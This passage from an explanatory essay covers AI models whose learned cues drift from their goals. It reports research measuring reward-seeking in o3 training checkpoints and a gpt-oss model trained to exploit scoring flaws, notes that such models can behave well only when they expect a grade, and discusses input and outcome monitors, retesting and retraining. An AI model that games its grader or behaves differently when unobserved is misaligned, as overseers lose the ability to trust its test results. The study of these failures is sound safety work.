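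Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to measure it. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain programming style while the model's developers prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (use of the style when the grader likes it) − (use of the style when the developers like it)

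If the first rate is 80% and the second is 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero. The researchers also replaced the developers with users or an invented European law.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, stayed small. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded strongly affected whether the late version kept the promise, but had much less effect on the early version.

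Two checks support the measure. When the researchers trained models to please a particular party, the largest gap on short programming tasks favoured that party. A version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

Reward-seeking increased during this one training run, but the results don't show that variety caused the increase, because the researchers compared earlier and later stages, not varied and uniform training. The effect also may not generalize to other models. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Any of several differences between the two models could explain this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of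 RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help settle such questions.

If a model comes to rely on the grader's approval, training on cases that separate the cue from the goal can't easily correct it. The CoinRun agent lost reward when the coin moved, but a reward-seeking model never loses reward by doing what the grader approves of. If the grader makes a mistake, the model gets more reward by going along with it. Minimax regret training has the same limitation because it calculates regret from the reward.

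Even with a perfect grader, pursuing the goal would not earn approval when no one is grading. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing a reward-seeking model for bad behaviour may only change what it believes about the grader. They recommend checking for reward-seeking during training, because a model that behaves well whenever it expects a grade can also pass the tests before release.

### What inputs can't reveal

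After release, the easiest way to look for signs of this failure is to monitor the system's inputs. A drift detector compares recent inputs with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. Because it works without checking whether any decision was right, it can raise the alarm as soon as enough unusual inputs have arrived, possibly before the system has done much harm.

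When a cue stops tracking its goal, P(goal met | input, action) changes, but a detector that monitors only inputs can measure only P(input). If the input distribution stays the same, any rule based on inputs alone will raise an alarm exactly as often as it did before. A more sophisticated input detector won't help, because the inputs contain no information about the change.

| Change | What an input monitor could see |
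|---|---|
| The coin moves to the middle of the level | The new position, in the picture |
| A user asks about events in 2026 | A date later than the training data |
| Correct answers are no longer always option A | Nothing unusual, unless it can solve the problems |
| A new product line runs hot by design | More hot readings, but failing bearings would look the same |
| Fish leave the cold green water | Nothing |

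Input monitors also raise alarms about harmless changes, such as a switch to photographs taken at dusk. Developers can use an alarm to decide where to look, but they still have to check whether the system's decisions have become worse.

### Watching outcomes

A detector that monitors outcomes can catch a cue that has stopped tracking its goal, even if the inputs look normal. One simple design keeps a running total that rises by 7 with each mistake, falls by 3 with each success, and never goes below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 30.

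If the cue is right 90% of the time, the average change per decision is

0.1 × 7 − 0.9 × 3 = −2

so the total stays near zero, and a false alarm occurs only about once in several thousand decisions. If the cue's reliability drops to 50%, the average change becomes

0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = +2

and the total reaches 30 after about 15 decisions. A drop to 70% is harder to detect, because the average change is then zero and the total reaches 30 only through a run of bad luck, which takes several times as long. Lowering the alarm level would catch small drops sooner but would cause more false alarms, the same trade-off between noise and lag that governs the update rate.

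The alarm goes off after 15 decisions whose outcomes somebody has checked. If people check one decision in 20, the system will have made about 300 decisions by then. They should also randomly choose which decisions to check. The factory model stops machines that run hot, so nobody finds out whether those machines would have broken down. The factory has to let a few hot machines keep running under supervision to learn that the model's cue has failed.

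Some outcomes take so long to appear that even a good detector catches the failure late. Suppose biologists tag 20 juvenile penguins each year and raise an alarm if five or fewer survive. If the birds' fates are independent and the survival rate is steady, this would cause a false alarm in about 2% of years at the old survival rate of 50%, and would catch a drop to 19% in about 84% of years. But each result would take a year and would not show why the birds had died. In reality, the study that tracked the young birds to the wrong feeding grounds began about 15 years after the fish off South Africa started to move.

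For AI systems, developers can also monitor a model's internal activity, which is available immediately. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used such a monitor on Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A model can be aware of a grader without seeking reward. Such a monitor can indicate that a model is using a particular cue, but people have to suspect that cue first.

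### Asking for help

A system that recognises an unfamiliar situation can ask a person or decline to act. This can prevent harm altogether, because the system reacts before it makes the decision. Asking is worthwhile when

P(mistake) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

If making a mistake is 20 times as bad as asking a question, the system should ask whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. This assumes that the person knows the answer and that the system can estimate its own chance of error.

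Asking for help depends on the model's estimate of its own chance of error, which can be wrong. A model whose cue was right 98% of the time in training may estimate that chance at 2% and never ask for help. If the link between the cue and the goal then breaks without changing the inputs, the estimate will stay the same even when the model is wrong every time. Asking for help therefore fails in the same cases as monitoring inputs. A system can catch some of these failures by also asking people about a small random sample of its high-confidence decisions. People can then feed the answers into a detector that monitors outcomes.

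One human answer raised the success rate of Armstrong and colleagues' agent from 65% to 72%. The agent asked which goal it should pursue, which is more useful than asking for the right move in a single level. But it could ask only because the researchers had given it levels in which the two goals required different actions.

Pęzik and colleagues found that released language models vary widely in how often they decline to answer, even when asked about events they have probably never read about. Declining is harder still when a model knows an answer that used to be right, such as a function that has since changed.

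### Testing again on a schedule

Developers can also retest a released model at regular intervals. If a link breaks at a random moment between two tests, the next test comes half an interval later on average, or about three months later when tests are six months apart. A good outcome detector is faster, but a test can cover dangerous situations that seldom come up in ordinary use.

A test needs new questions to catch this failure, because a model whose weights haven't changed will do about as well on last year's test as it did last year, even if the world has changed. The test also has to examine the behaviour that matters, since a model can state the right year and still use the wrong verb tense, as some did in van Adrichem and colleagues' study.

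Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how large such a test should be. Suppose that developers draw requirements at random from the whole family, check each one on a few new examples, and approve the model only if it passes every check. They want at most a 5% chance of approving a model that violates more than 5% of all requirements by a margin of over 0.1. The theorem then asks for

- 2 × log(1/0.05) / 0.05 ≈ 120 requirements
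- log 2 / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 35 examples of each

or 4,200 examples in total. This is affordable, but the guarantee holds only if the family represents what people currently want from the system and the examples come from the world as it is now. A model that only just meets its requirements may also fail by bad luck.

The calculation also assumes that developers finished the model before they drew the test. If they use the results to fix the model, they need new requirements to find out whether the fix worked. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, for example, training on scenarios close to the blackmail test made the results on that test look much better but didn't improve the results of the separate audit.

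### Training again

Monitoring and testing can show that a cue is outdated, but they don't change how the model uses it. Continued training can change that if the new data include cases where the old cue gives the wrong answer, with correct feedback on those cases. It is the slowest response because developers have to collect the cases, train the model and test it again before release.

The benefits can be large. At Bosch, cost-related indicators fell by more than 40%. But a correction may not spread as far as the shortcut did. Some models that had learned to choose option A recovered in maths but kept the habit in other subjects. Updating after every few outcomes isn't a safe way to save time, because a fast learner also reacts to noise.

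Developers also need to know whether later training will undo earlier corrections. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training a small Claude model on constitution documents and then with reinforcement learning, and the improvement from the documents persisted. But the reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would last through long training on something unrelated, such as programming.

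A rough calculation shows which delays matter most. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and people check one in 20. If the cue's reliability drops from 90% to 50%, the system makes 400 more mistakes a day. The outcome detector gets the 15 results it needs from less than a day's decisions, but retraining takes a week.

| Time until outcomes are known | Extra mistakes if the system runs until retraining ends | Extra mistakes if people suspend it at the alarm |
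|---|---|---|
| 30 days | About 14,900 | About 12,100 |
| 1 day | About 3,300 | About 500 |

Faster retraining makes little difference when outcomes take a month to arrive, because most of the harm happens before anyone knows about it. When outcomes arrive within a day, most of the remaining harm comes from leaving the system running during retraining. Having a person or a simpler backup rule take over when the alarm goes off prevents about 85% of that harm.
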